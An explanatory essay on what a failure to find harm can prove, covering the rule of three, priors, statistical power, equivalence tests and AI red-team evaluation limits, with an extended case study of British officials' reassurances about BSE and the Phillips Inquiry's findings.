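Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar mathematics to tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour. If a model responds harmlessly to all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%. Kaur also asks how well such a result distinguishes a more dangerous model from one that is half as dangerous. If the two possible rates of harm are 1% and 0.5%, 520 harmless responses cut the odds of the higher rate to about a fourteenth of their earlier value, so a prior probability of 20% falls to about 2%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall by less than a quarter, and the same prior falls only to 16%. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 harmless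 responses would not halve its odds.

Kaur still sees value in such tests because they work well for common harms. For rare harms, making a test better at telling dangerous models from safe ones helps more than making it longer. In an example with made-up rates, skilled testers succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list at the 0.1% and 0.05% rates. But if the testers succeed just as often against safe models as against dangerous ones, their failure gives no evidence about which kind they faced.

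### Why the upper bound is not a best estimate

People who learn the rule of three can make the opposite mistake and treat the upper bound as the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent to make scans clearer, and the standard agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The upper bound for the new agent is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, but this is no reason to think the new agent is worse, because 167 patients are too few to tell the two apart. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

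Winkler and colleagues recommend using what doctors knew beforehand. Their prior puts the average risk of the new agent at 0.15%, with a 95% chance that it is below 0.75%. After 167 patients show no harm, the average falls to 0.022% and the upper bound to 0.11%. The drop is large for such a small study because the prior already gave most of its weight to risks very close to zero. When they tried weaker and stronger priors with the same average, the upper bound varied widely but never exceeded 0.4%. This method works when a new product closely resembles an old one with a long record. For a new disease, people could reasonably disagree about the prior by a factor of a hundred.

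A high estimate can also be the less cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at up to 1 in 4,300. At that rate, Casey's chance of having the disorder was about 2%, compared with about 5% using the best estimate of the rate. Assuming the higher false-positive rate would have made her parents and doctors less worried than they should have been.

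Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate of an event's probability after n trials without one. In one of their examples, about 1% of sepsis cases nationally ended in a preventable death, and a hospital that changed its treatment then had none in 50 patients. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they take to suggest an improvement. But a hospital that had changed nothing would have no preventable deaths in 50 patients about 60% of the time, so an estimate without a range can mislead, as an upper bound can.

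### "No significant difference"

The rule of three applies when a search finds no cases of the harm. But many harms, such as cancers and heart attacks, also happen to people who were never exposed to the suspected cause, so researchers have to compare an exposed group with an unexposed one. By convention, they call a difference "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A study's statistical power is its sensitivity to an effect of a given size, meaning the probability that it will find a significant difference if the effect is real.

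Suppose a study follows 1,000 people who eat a certain additive and 1,000 who do not, and the additive doubles the risk of a disease from 1% to 2%. On average, the study will find 20 cases in the first group and 10 in the second. That difference would not be significant by the standard test, since a gap of that size arises by chance about 7% of the time. The study's power is about 45%, so it would miss a doubling of risk more often than it would detect one. The researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to raise the power to 80%.

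Bayes' rule shows how much the null result should reassure us. If the probability that the additive doubles the risk was 20% before the study, and the false-alarm rate is the conventional 5%, a non-significant result lowers that probability to about 13%. That is some reassurance, but much less than most people would take from a headline saying that scientists had found no difference.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, complained that doctors called trials that found no significant difference "negative", as if they had shown that two treatments were equally good. They described a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. If the difference the researchers cared about was real, the trial had a 5% chance of detecting it, the same as its chance of a false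 alarm if there was no difference. A null result was therefore equally likely either way and should not have changed anyone's mind. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Weak studies can also hide a benefit for years. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five of which found a significant effect. Together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but the many non-significant results had long delayed acceptance of the drugs. Altman and Bland also listed public claims that rested on an absence of evidence, including one about the possible transmission of BSE from cows. They asked in August 1995 whether anyone could be comfortable that the risk was negligible,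 seven months before the government announced that BSE had passed to humans.

The same problem arises with AI. *PresenceBench* (2026) tested how language models adapt to a user's state of mind. Models given a policy for adapting to the user had 6 safety failures in 72 cases, compared with 1 in 72 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from 0.6 percentage points fewer failures to 15.7 points more. The paper reports these numbers and does not claim that the policy makes models less safe. Someone who read only "no significant difference in safety" would not learn that the data were compatible with a large increase in failures.

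### Showing that a difference is small

A study that aims to show that something is harmless has to be designed for that purpose. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they consider too small to matter. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large unless the data rule it out. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out an increase as large as the margin and the other to rule out an equally large decrease. With the conventional 5% cut-off for each test, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. If only an increase in harm matters, researchers can run just the first test, which is called a non-inferiority test.

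Suppose both groups of 1,000 in the additive study have exactly 10 cases. The observed difference is zero, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to +0.7 percentage points. If the margin is half a point, the study fails to show equivalence. With 10,000 people and 100 cases in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.2 points either way, and the study does show equivalence. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either case.

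Martin Burton, writing for the medical research network Cochrane, says that reviewers with a large body of evidence can conclude that a treatment "does not work" for practical purposes, because any effect must be trivially small. Deciding what counts as trivial is difficult. An increase of half a percentage point may not matter to a doctor choosing between two headache pills. But if a million people eat an additive that raises the risk of a fatal disease by that much, about 5,000 more of them will die. Before they see the results, researchers should therefore decide how large an effect they will count as trivial, and explain their choice.

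### Trials unlike real use

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble the situations in which people could come to harm. Testing thalidomide only on adult men would never have revealed that it damages unborn babies. Suppose a product passes 300 tests covering 98% of the ways people use it, and nobody tests the other 2%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate of harm for the uses that the tests covered. The bound for all uses is about 3%, because all the untested uses might cause harm. More tests of the same uses could not bring it below 2%.

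The trials must also be independent. If 300 test prompts are rewordings of 30 questions, and an AI model always responds the same way to every rewording of a question, the tester has in effect run 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

In 1939 the British astrophysicist Arthur Eddington told a story about a search that could never have succeeded. A scientist who studies fish casts a net into the sea, examines the catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller ones that the net cannot catch. The scientist replies that anything the net can't catch is not a fish. The University of St Andrews reproduces the story in a collection of Eddington's remarks.

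Eddington was writing about physics, and his net stood for the "sensory and intellectual equipment" people use to gain scientific knowledge. Sober used the story to show when an observation is evidence. He compared two hypotheses about a lake: that all its fish are above a certain length, and that only half of them are. If the net lets small fish through, so that its sensitivity to them in Bayes' rule is zero, it will fill up with large ones whichever hypothesis is true, and the catch gives no reason to prefer either.

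Casting the same net again does not help. If the scientist caught 3,000 fish and none were small, the rule of three would put the share of small fish below 0.1%. That would be right for the fish that end up in the net, but it can't be used to estimate the share in the sea. The onlooker found the mistake by looking at the holes in the net, and the scientist could have done the same before catching anything.

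### Harm that appears after the study ends

Stopping too early can make a search insensitive in the same way. Let F be the share of eventual cases that appear before the researchers stop looking. If an exposure will eventually harm a proportion p of people, the researchers can expect to see harm in only p × F of them. If a study of n people finds no harm, the upper bound on the proportion eventually harmed is therefore about 3/(n × F) instead of 3/n.

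Suppose researchers follow 3,000 people for a year and none falls ill. If all the cases would have appeared by then, the upper bound on the risk is 0.1%. If only 1% would have appeared, the bound is 10%. A study of 300,000 people would bring it back down to 0.1%, so a larger sample can compensate when a few cases appear early. If no case can appear within the year, F is zero, and a study of any size sets no upper bound and leaves a 20% prior probability of danger at 20%.

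Doctors can estimate F from past cases of an established disease, but not from early data on a new one, because a long incubation period and a harmless exposure both produce no cases at first. For a new disease, researchers can borrow an estimate from a similar disease or wait. The total amount of observation can also mislead. Following 10,000 people for one year and following 1,000 people for ten years both give 10,000 "person-years" of data, but if the illness takes at least five years to appear, only the ten-year study can detect it.

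## What British officials said about mad cow disease, and what had been looked for

British officials first acknowledged BSE in cattle in November 1986. For the next nine years, ministers, medical officers and scientific advisers assured the public in various ways that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably given people a new and always fatal brain disease, now known as variant CJD (vCJD). Whether each assurance was justified depends on what anyone could have found out by the time it was given.

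What is now the National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit (NCJDRSU) ran the main search for human cases. Doctors refer patients with suspected CJD to the unit, which investigates each case. Surveillance began in May 1990, according to NCJDRSU's *32nd Annual Report 2023* (2025). The first known victim of vCJD, Stephen Churchill, died in 1995 aged 19, and two more people died of it that year, according to The Independent's *How one cow's death led to an epidemic*. The table lists the main statements alongside these dates.

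| Date | Speaker and claim | Time since officials acknowledged BSE | Human surveillance so far | Deaths from vCJD so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1989 | Southwood committee: risk to people "remote" | 2 years 3 months | None | 0 |
| May 1990 | Acheson: everyone can safely eat beef | 3 years 6 months | About two weeks | 0 |
| March 1993 | Calman: beef is safe to eat | 6 years 4 months | 2 years 10 months | 0 |
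| January 1994 | Calman: "no evidence whatever" that BSE causes CJD | 7 years 2 months | 3 years 8 months | 0 |
| October 1995 | Calman: "currently" no scientific evidence of a link | 8 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | At least 1 |
| December 1995 | Dorrell: "no conceivable risk" | 9 years 1 month | 5 years 7 months | At least 1 |

Until 1995, even a perfect surveillance unit would have found no deaths, although many people had already eaten the meat that would kill them.

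### Inside the ministry, 1986 to 1988

In the first year hardly anyone could have looked for human cases, because few people outside the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) knew that BSE existed. *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, by the science policy researchers van Zwanenberg and Millstone, draws largely on evidence from the later public inquiry to describe how the ministry handled the news. MAFF was responsible for both promoting the food industry and protecting the public from dangerous food. In December 1986 it put scientists at its Central Veterinary Laboratory under strict confidentiality, and in the first half of 1987 it limited what it told even its own veterinary service. Most of the medical profession did not hear of BSE until early 1988, so doctors' silence in 1987 was not evidence that beef was safe.

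The ministry also decided against making BSE notifiable, which would have obliged farmers to report it. One official worried that making it notifiable might suggest to the public that "we know something they don't". By mid-1988 about 1,200 cases had been recorded, almost certainly an undercount, and most of those animals had gone for human food. Paying farmers to destroy those animals would have cost about £1.5 million. Officials proposed such a scheme in February 1988, but the minister, John MacGregor, rejected it because he could not see where the money would come from and thought the scheme would hurt exports.

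At about the same time, a senior official in MAFF's animal health group gave colleagues a much better account of the risk than the public would get. The official said that there was no evidence that people could catch BSE, "but we cannot say there is no risk", and that the ministry had to face the possibility that the disease could jump to another species.

### "Remote"

The Chief Medical Officer, Donald Acheson, learned about BSE in March 1988, when MAFF wanted his support for leaving sick cattle in the food supply. He insisted on asking outside experts. A small committee under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, first met on 20 June 1988 and that day told the government to keep visibly sick cattle out of food and to compensate their owners.

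In its February 1989 report, the committee described the risk to people as "remote", but added that if this assessment was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". For years afterwards, ministers and officials quoted the first judgement as though it were an established finding and overlooked the warning.

The committee had no human data, because nobody was yet monitoring CJD for signs of a link with BSE and any human cases might take decades to appear. It relied instead on what was known about scrapie, the sheep disease that BSE resembled. MAFF's scientists suspected that cattle had caught BSE from feed containing the remains of infected sheep. If BSE was scrapie in a new host, and people did not catch scrapie, perhaps they would not catch BSE.

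The claim about scrapie was well supported by Brown and colleagues' 1987 findings and by the roughly 250 years in which British people had eaten sheep from infected flocks. CJD was also about as common in Australia and New Zealand, whose flocks had no scrapie, as in countries with scrapie. If eating infected sheep were a common cause of CJD, the rates should have differed.

That comparison could have missed a rare effect. Partly because of a possible link with CJD, the US Department of Agriculture decided in the mid-1970s that sheep and goats with scrapie, or exposed to it, should not go into human or animal food. Britain took no similar step.

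To extend the result to BSE, officials had to assume that BSE had come from scrapie and that the infection had kept the same range of hosts after passing into cattle. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone's account shows that both assumptions were doubtful. Experiments published in 1987 had indicated that once a strain of scrapie had jumped to a new species, nobody could predict which others it would infect. The origin of BSE is still in dispute. *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows* (Aldy and Viscusi, 2013) traces it to sheep, while van Zwanenberg and Millstone think it could equally have begun as a spontaneous disease of cattle or come from some other source.

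Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an official in 1989 thought each premise was 80% likely and independent of the other. The chance that both were true would be 64%, leaving a 36% chance that at least one was false. In that case, two and a half centuries of eating mutton would be no guide to the safety of beef. The official might still think human infection unlikely, but would need another reason.

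Scientists also drew a more worrying conclusion from the comparison. In May 1988 senior government advisers attended a meeting at the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, where scrapie and CJD were both discussed. The minutes record the conclusion that, by analogy, BSE "may be transmissible to humans".

### The ban on offal

Keeping visibly sick cattle out of food did not keep BSE out, because infected cattle look healthy for three to five years and farmers send most beef cattle to slaughter before they are three. In the late 1980s no test could reliably identify an infected animal before it showed symptoms, so the only way to deal with those animals was to remove the most dangerous parts of every carcass.

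Southwood's committee did not recommend this for the general food supply. Southwood said in 1996 that they had thought a ban on all cattle brains was "a no-goer", because MAFF already considered their other proposals revolutionary. In November 1989 the government introduced a ban covering the brain, spinal cord, spleen, thymus, tonsils and intestines of cattle more than six months old. Pet food and meat products companies had already told MAFF that they would stop using the same tissues anyway.

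By then people had eaten a great deal of infected meat. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite one estimate that between mid-1988 and the end of 1989, people ate 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the average incubation period. The ban could not help anyone who had already caught the disease from that meat.

The ban also could not make later beef entirely free of BSE. When officials chose which tissues to ban, no experiments had shown which organs of an infected cow carried the disease. They picked tissues that were easy to remove and worth little. They left out lymph nodes and nerves outside the spinal cord, which were probably infectious too, because butchers could not practicably cut them all out, and liver, because it probably carried less infection and was worth money. The exemption for calves made sense only if cows did not pass BSE to their young, yet scientists already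 knew that ewes passed scrapie to their lambs. Officials used scrapie to argue that people were safe, but ignored this evidence from it when they exempted calves.

Two slaughterhouse practices added to the risk. Machines that stripped the remaining meat from bones also picked up nervous tissue, and the resulting paste, called mechanically recovered meat, went into cheap meat products. At a MAFF meeting in September 1989, attendees recognised the possible danger but agreed not to raise it, because admitting it would make it hard to defend leaving other tissues out of the ban. In February 1990, the environmental health officers who enforced the rules in slaughterhouses pointed out that splitting a skull to remove the brain contaminated the meat on the head. They asked that workers remove this meat first. A senior official advised against new rules, arguing they would "fuel debate on BSE generally"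 and lead to demands about spinal cords.

Officials had two arguments for the safety of beef. The first was that BSE, like scrapie, did not infect people. The second was that even if it could, the ban kept the dangerous tissue out of food. As the first argument weakened, the case for safety depended more on the second, and so on what happened in several hundred slaughterhouses every working day. A lack of human cases could not show whether the ban was working, because any illness from contaminated meat would take years to appear.

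The reassurances probably weakened the ban. MAFF insisted there was no scientific need for it, and a representative of its enforcers later said it had looked like "a bit of window dressing". On unannounced visits in 1995, enforcement officers found about 48% of slaughterhouses breaking the rules. Some of the breaches may have been minor, but inspectors also found pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses that were supposed to be ready to eat.

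### May to July 1990

In May 1990 vets announced that a pet cat had died of a spongiform brain disease never before described in cats. Cats do not catch scrapie. If the cat had caught BSE from its food, BSE could infect species that scrapie could not, and the second premise of the scrapie argument was false. One cat did not prove this, but it was the first evidence from outside the laboratory that a domestic animal might catch BSE by eating it.

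On 16 May Acheson announced that everyone could eat British beef safely, including children and hospital patients. He said he had checked with the leading experts and that they saw no scientific justification for avoiding it. National surveillance of CJD had begun about two weeks earlier. That month, however, a new expert group, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), told policy makers that too little was known to justify stating categorically that there was no risk to people.

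The Agriculture Minister, John Gummer, went further than Acheson. On 7 June he assured MPs that British beef was "perfectly safe" and that there was "clear scientific evidence" for this. This claim is much stronger than saying there was no evidence of danger, because it implies that somebody had tested beef and found it safe. No experiment or survey done by June 1990 could have supplied that evidence. The reasons for optimism were still the comparison with scrapie, which the cat's illness had just weakened, and a seven-month-old ban that left some possibly infectious tissue in food.

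In July SEAC wrote to Acheson in support of his advice that people could eat beef, and attached an annex explaining its reasoning. An earlier draft, which had gone round the Department of Health and MAFF for comments, included two passages that were later cut. One stated that the ban did not cover some edible offal that had "on rare occasions" shown low levels of infectivity. The other stated that some people wanted an absolute guarantee of safety and that no scientist could give one for British beef. The MAFF official who sent the document to ministers told them that the "most potentially inflammatory" passages had gone.

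A careful reader could have used these sentences to judge how far to trust the reassurance. The edited advice was not false, and SEAC did believe that the risk from beef was very small. But a reader would assume that experts who knew of gaps in the ban would mention them, and SEAC had done so in a draft that the public did not see.

### Studies that came late or not at all

Some of the ignorance was unavoidable. Animals also incubate BSE for a long time, so an experiment on mice can take a year or two and one on cattle several years. Scientists learned only in 1994 that a cow could catch BSE by eating a piece of infected tissue about the size of a peppercorn. This helped to explain why cattle born after 1988 were still falling ill, even though the government had that year banned protein from cattle and sheep in their own feed. Mills could still put the protein in feed for pigs and poultry,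 and traces got into cattle feed made on the same machinery.

But van Zwanenberg and Millstone also list studies that MAFF could have started much sooner. The simplest was a slaughterhouse survey, in which scientists would have examined the brains of a random sample of apparently healthy cattle to estimate how many infected animals were entering the food supply. The laboratories had room for the work, and it would have been fairly cheap. The one such survey, done in 1999, covered only cattle that were already barred from human food.

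Such a survey would have missed animals in the early stages of infection, whose brains still looked normal, but either result would have been informative. If scientists had examined 3,000 randomly chosen brains and found no disease, they could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 slaughtered cattle had BSE at a detectable stage. If they had found several infected brains, ministers could have gauged how much depended on the offal ban.

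Another experiment was meant to test whether BSE came from scrapie, by feeding cattle scrapie-infected material and seeing whether they developed BSE. It did not begin until 1996, about eight years after officials had started using the scrapie theory to reassure the public. MAFF did not start funding research on whether cows pass BSE to their calves until 1989, although that year's offal ban exempted young calves.

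The ministry also limited who could investigate BSE. Once the disease became notifiable, the brains of infected cattle belonged to MAFF, which was very reluctant to share them with leading American researchers. It also kept the Public Health Laboratory Service out of BSE policy altogether, although the service was Britain's main organisation for detecting new human diseases and the best placed to find out whether people were at risk. The Chief Medical Officer for Wales recalled that officials feared involving the service would amount to admitting that they might be.

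Before March 1996 nobody carried out a full audit of the ways BSE could reach people. Beef was one, but manufacturers also used cattle tissue in vaccines, surgical thread, gelatine and cosmetics. Officials and advisory committees looked at several of these uses separately, but without a complete list they could not tell what they had missed.

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that MAFF put beef sales ahead of public health, a charge that the inquiry rejected. Their list of missing studies does not depend on that charge. An official who said in 1993 or 1994 that there was no evidence of danger was speaking for a government that had not done several of the obvious studies.

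### Calman's statements and the surveillance unit

The epidemic in cattle was still growing when Kenneth Calman succeeded Acheson in 1991. It peaked in 1992 and 1993, when 36,771 animals fell ill in one year, about 0.3% of the national herd. In March 1993, after newspapers reported that a dairy farmer with BSE in his herd had died of CJD, Calman repeated Acheson's assurance that beef was safe to eat. He made his "no evidence whatever" statement in January 1994.

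By then he could at least point to a search. The surveillance unit was good at its work and had been searching for nearly four years. But it could find a new disease in only two ways, and neither was likely to work so early.

One was to notice a rise in deaths from CJD. Ordinary CJD, which has no known cause in most patients, killed a few dozen people in Britain each year in the early 1990s. If the average is 40 deaths a year, chance alone will move the count up or down by six or more in over a third of years. Three extra deaths, the number that vCJD caused in 1995, would not stand out.

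The other way was to notice patients whose illness was unusual. Ordinary CJD mostly affects people in their sixties and progresses within months. Patients with vCJD were much younger, their illness lasted longer, and their brains looked different under the microscope. The unit eventually found vCJD this way, from only a handful of cases. But the method could not work until those cases appeared, and it depended on doctors thinking of CJD when a teenager became depressed or unsteady.

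The first known victim was already dead when Calman made his more guarded statement, in October 1995, that there was no scientific evidence of a link. Soon afterwards, doctors published reports of CJD in two British teenagers. Two cases could have been a coincidence, and researchers did not yet know that they were looking at a new disease, so his statement was defensible when he made it, although it was becoming less so each week.

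In December Sir Bernard Tomlinson, a well-known brain specialist, said publicly that he had stopped eating beefburgers. The phrase "no conceivable risk" came from a television interview in which Stephen Dorrell, the Health Secretary, was asked about the danger. No search could have justified that phrase, because even a long and sensitive search cannot rule out harm below some rate. The government was itself tightening the rules that month, with a ban on making mechanically recovered meat from cattle backbones.

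Calman later defended the word "safe", telling the public inquiry in October 1998 that he had meant the risk was negligible. *Safe beef ‘did not mean zero risk’* (1998), a report by the farming news service FWi, quotes him as saying that when people call a driver safe, they do not mean the driver will never have an accident. He is right about how people use the word, but they call a driver safe after years of driving without accidents, during which a bad driver would probably have had one. In 1994 people had been exposed to BSE for perhaps a decade, but the disease might take several decades to appear.

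### March 1996 and the number of deaths

By March 1996 the surveillance unit had identified ten people with the unusual form of the disease, all of them under 42. SEAC concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE, probably before the offal ban of 1989, and Dorrell told Parliament this on 20 March. The evidence was still circumstantial, because it was based on a new disease appearing in the country with nearly all the BSE. Over the next two years, laboratory studies supplied direct evidence, including signs that BSE and vCJD matched each other and differed from both scrapie and ordinary CJD.

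The latest count, from NCJDRSU (2025), is 178 deaths in the United Kingdom up to 10 February 2025. Examination of the brain confirmed the diagnosis in 123 of them, and the other 55 are classed as probable. No known patient was still alive. Annual deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, more than ten years after the offal ban.

The final figures show that the early search could have found little. None of the 178 had died by January 1994, and only three (1.7%) had died by the end of 1995.

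The count is also far lower than many scientists feared. Britain had about 58 million people in the mid-1990s, so vCJD has killed about one in 325,000 of them. Someone could reasonably call that a remote risk for each person who ate beef. Aldy and Viscusi, who regard British policy on BSE as a disaster, accept that the mass deaths some had predicted did not occur. But officials had no way of knowing the toll would be this low, so it does not show that their assurances were well founded. In 1999, when dozens of people had already died, one researcher estimated that the number of cases still to come could be anywhere from a hundred or fewer to a million.

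## What the Phillips Inquiry found wrong with the reassurance

A public inquiry chaired by Lord Phillips of Worth Matravers, a senior judge, spent nearly three years examining how ministers and officials had handled BSE. The government published the inquiry's 16-volume report in October 2000. It covers events up to 20 March 1996, when the government announced that BSE had probably infected people.

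The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concluded that the government's "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". It also found that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". The government believed that the risk to people was remote, and so it was preoccupied with preventing "an alarmist over-reaction". The Inquiry found that most of those who dealt with BSE before March 1996 "emerge with credit", and that their measures were sensible, though not always prompt or properly enforced.

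The finding that the government did not lie depends on what ministers and officials believed. The Inquiry thought they felt "in their heart of hearts" that BSE would never infect people. According to The Independent, it found that many of them felt this even though they could see, objectively, that there was a risk. An official who feels this way and says beef is safe is not lying, but the feeling is not evidence that beef is safe. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* reported the Inquiry's verdict that the government had misled the public for years but had not deliberately lied.

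Phillips explained the mistake in a lecture in April 2001, which the Foundation for Science and Technology (2001) printed in its journal. After the secrecy of the first few months, he said, the government neither misinformed the public nor concealed information. But it did not admit uncertainty, or that the comparison with scrapie was becoming less and less convincing. He called this "a campaign of reassurance, if not of sedation".

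### Two reasons for calling beef safe

Officials had argued both that BSE could not infect people and that, even if it could, the offal ban kept it out of food. Someone who hears only "beef is safe" cannot tell which claim the speaker means.

The BSE Inquiry found that some public statements did not explain that beef was safe only if people observed the precautions, and so gave the impression that BSE could not pass to people at all. The Inquiry criticised Donald Acheson's assurance of May 1990 for this, and Kenneth Calman's repetition of it in March 1993. Hugh Pennington, a bacteriologist who reviewed the report for the London Review of Books, noted that Scotland's Chief Medical Officer received the same criticism.

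Press releases from John Gummer, the Agriculture Minister, passed this test, and the Inquiry did not criticise them. But it did find some fault with ministers. In Hansard (2001), the record of debates in Parliament, a later Agriculture Minister, Nick Brown, told MPs that the Inquiry had found ministers were wrong to go beyond the advice they received when they vouched for beef, and that they should have stressed how much its safety depended on the precautions.

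The Meat and Livestock Commission, which promoted British meat, gave the public an even more misleading account. FWi's *BSE* reports that the Inquiry found the commission's statements in 1990 exaggerated the safety of beef and suggested that the precautions had been unnecessary. The commission also sent government advisers a list of model answers to questions about BSE. The Inquiry criticised the commission's 1995 advertisements for hyperbole.

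In January 1994, Calman said that there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE causes CJD, and the Inquiry did not criticise his wording. As a statement about the evidence, it was true, but it left out as much as Acheson's assurance had. Calman did not say how little the surveillance unit could have found by then, and anyone who assumed that the search had been good enough would conclude that BSE could not infect people. The Inquiry's test for whether a speaker left out the precautions can miss a failure to mention the weakness of the search.

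Phillips came closer to this point in his lecture, where he listed the repeated assurance that there was "no evidence" of BSE passing to people and the assurance that beef was safe as parts of the same campaign.

The Inquiry also had an example of the reassurance being misunderstood. The *Mirror* took Calman to be saying that people could not catch BSE, which he had not said. One newspaper's mistake does not show what most people thought, and journalists often simplify. But people who relied on the *Mirror* for news got its version instead of his, so they had no chance to notice his careful wording.

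### The damage to trust and to the precautions

When the truth came out in March 1996, the public felt betrayed. According to the Inquiry, people thought the government had deliberately misled them. The Inquiry's findings show that the government had misled them but had not lied. People also lost confidence in what the government told them about other risks.

Phillips expected this distrust to last. He mentioned a recent headline, "Whitehall Funds Hush-Hush Production of GM Fish", and suspected that everything in the article was already public. Once people believe officials hide things, they may see secrecy even in what officials have published.

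Since 1990, the reassurance had also been weakening the ban on certain offal in food. The ban was there in case BSE could kill people, but the BSE Inquiry found that the government did not tell this to the staff who had to carry out and enforce it. Many of them believed that BSE was no threat to human life, and they were less rigorous as a result. A piece of spinal cord left in the meat might kill a customer, but a slaughterhouse worker could see removing all of it as a formality if the country's most senior doctor had said that everyone can safely eat beef.

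Beef was safe only if slaughterhouses followed the rules, but the assurances that it was safe gave them less reason to do so.

It is hard to say how much of the poor compliance the reassurance caused. The Inquiry also blamed the political desire for a "culture of deregulation", and removing every scrap of spinal cord takes time even for someone who believes it matters. Nobody compared slaughterhouses where staff knew of the possible risk to people with those where they did not. Inspectors counted breaches during unannounced visits in 1995, but they could not tell how many the reassurance had caused.

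Brown told MPs that the government's scientific advisers did not always have a full picture of what was happening in slaughterhouses. Phillips criticised the government for relying on SEAC, its expert committee on these diseases, to judge how well slaughterhouse practices worked, which was outside the committee's expertise. Ministers could then cite SEAC as support for saying that beef was safe, while SEAC was assuming that the ban worked.

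The same attitude slowed precautions in schools. When the offal ban came in, pupils were dissecting cows' eyes in biology lessons. The ban covered the brain, of which the eye is an extension, but left out eyes because nobody ate them. English officials then argued that it would be inconsistent to stop children dissecting something that was still legal to eat. The Scottish Education Department advised against the dissections in February 1990. The English department drafted guidance in August 1990, January 1991 and February 1992, but issued it only in December 1992, more than three years after someone first raised the danger seriously. The Inquiry attributed part of this delay to the policy of sedation and part to the civil service habit of polishing every document. The delay also made issuing guidance less attractive, because officials would have had to explain why it was late.

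### Fear of a scare

Phillips described a deep-seated belief within government that keeping the public too well informed was dangerous, because people were bound to overreact. One witness called the official approach "leaning into the wind". Officials expected newspapers to exaggerate the danger, so they played it down to compensate.

Officials had worried about public reaction from the beginning. When the Chief Veterinary Officer first told his minister about BSE, he warned that ill-informed publicity might lead to "hysterical demands for immediate, draconian Government measures", as van Zwanenberg and Millstone report. He also worried that other countries might stop buying British cattle. In 1987 a government vet wanted to publish his findings on the disease in a letter to the *Veterinary Record*. His superior cleared the letter, but then wrote to him that it should not appear, because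 of "possible effects on exports and the political implications".

The fear about exports turned out to be mistaken. Phillips said that foreign buyers did not react strongly enough. Britain kept exporting meat and bonemeal after learning that this feed could give cattle BSE, and in 2001 a committee of French senators asked Phillips why. He replied that the feed was still sold in Britain for pigs and poultry, and that Britain had told other European governments about the outbreak and its apparent cause.

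Even when public alarm really is exaggerated, an official who counters it by always sounding more confident than the evidence allows also has no way to signal that the evidence has got worse. Domestic cats began to catch BSE in 1990, and over the next five years the comparison with scrapie steadily weakened. The BSE Inquiry found that the government did not hide these discoveries. But the government never told the public that transmission to people now looked more likely. A reader would have had to work that out from the scientific news while officials kept repeating that beef was safe.

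### Saying "we are not sure"

Phillips thought the government could have been both more open and quicker to act. Towards the end of 1987, when cattle with symptoms of BSE were still going into human food, Lord Montagu of Beaulieu asked whether it was safe to eat them. MAFF, the agriculture ministry, decided it didn't know and passed the question to the Department of Health, which didn't know either. The question was then left for the Southwood committee, which did not meet until June 1988.

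Phillips thought "don't know" was reason enough to remove sick cattle from food at least six months earlier. The report's general lesson is "Uncertainty can justify action". A government that waits for evidence of harm before acting has to treat "no evidence" as good news in the meantime, while one that is willing to act on uncertainty can admit to it without appearing to neglect its duty.

The Inquiry also drew lessons about what to tell the public. To be believed, governments need trust, which they can earn only by being open, including about uncertainty. Even when a risk is unproven, they should not play down the precautions against it, and they should trust people to respond rationally. They should publish expert committees' advice with the reasoning behind it. The committees should not water down a risk assessment for fear of alarming the public, as happened when passages about gaps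 in the offal ban were cut from SEAC's 1990 paper on beef.

The hardest case for this policy was vaccines, some of which were made with material from cattle. Medicines officials judged that the risk of BSE from a vaccine was far smaller than the risk to children whose parents stopped vaccinating them. They took care to say nothing that might frighten parents. Phillips accepted that their concern may well have been realistic, and his committee found it hard to decide whether they had been wrong.

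The Inquiry decided that the public should have been told the whole truth, because in the long term people will trust information about risk only if they get it "warts and all". This prediction may be right, but Phillips offered no measurements to support it. Any children who missed a vaccination as a result would have been at risk straight away, while the benefit would have gone to people hearing official advice years later. BSE is the best evidence for his view, since it shows how much trust a government can lose when people discover what it left out.

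### Disputes over the verdict

Calman told the Inquiry in 1998 that by "safe" he had meant "free from unacceptable risk or harm", and that he had never ruled out BSE passing to people. According to FWi, he also said that his assurances assumed slaughterhouses were observing the offal ban, and that he was shocked to learn of the breaches. His definition of "safe" is reasonable, but the Inquiry complained that he had left out the condition on which his judgement depended. He could have met that complaint by adding a sentence about the ban.

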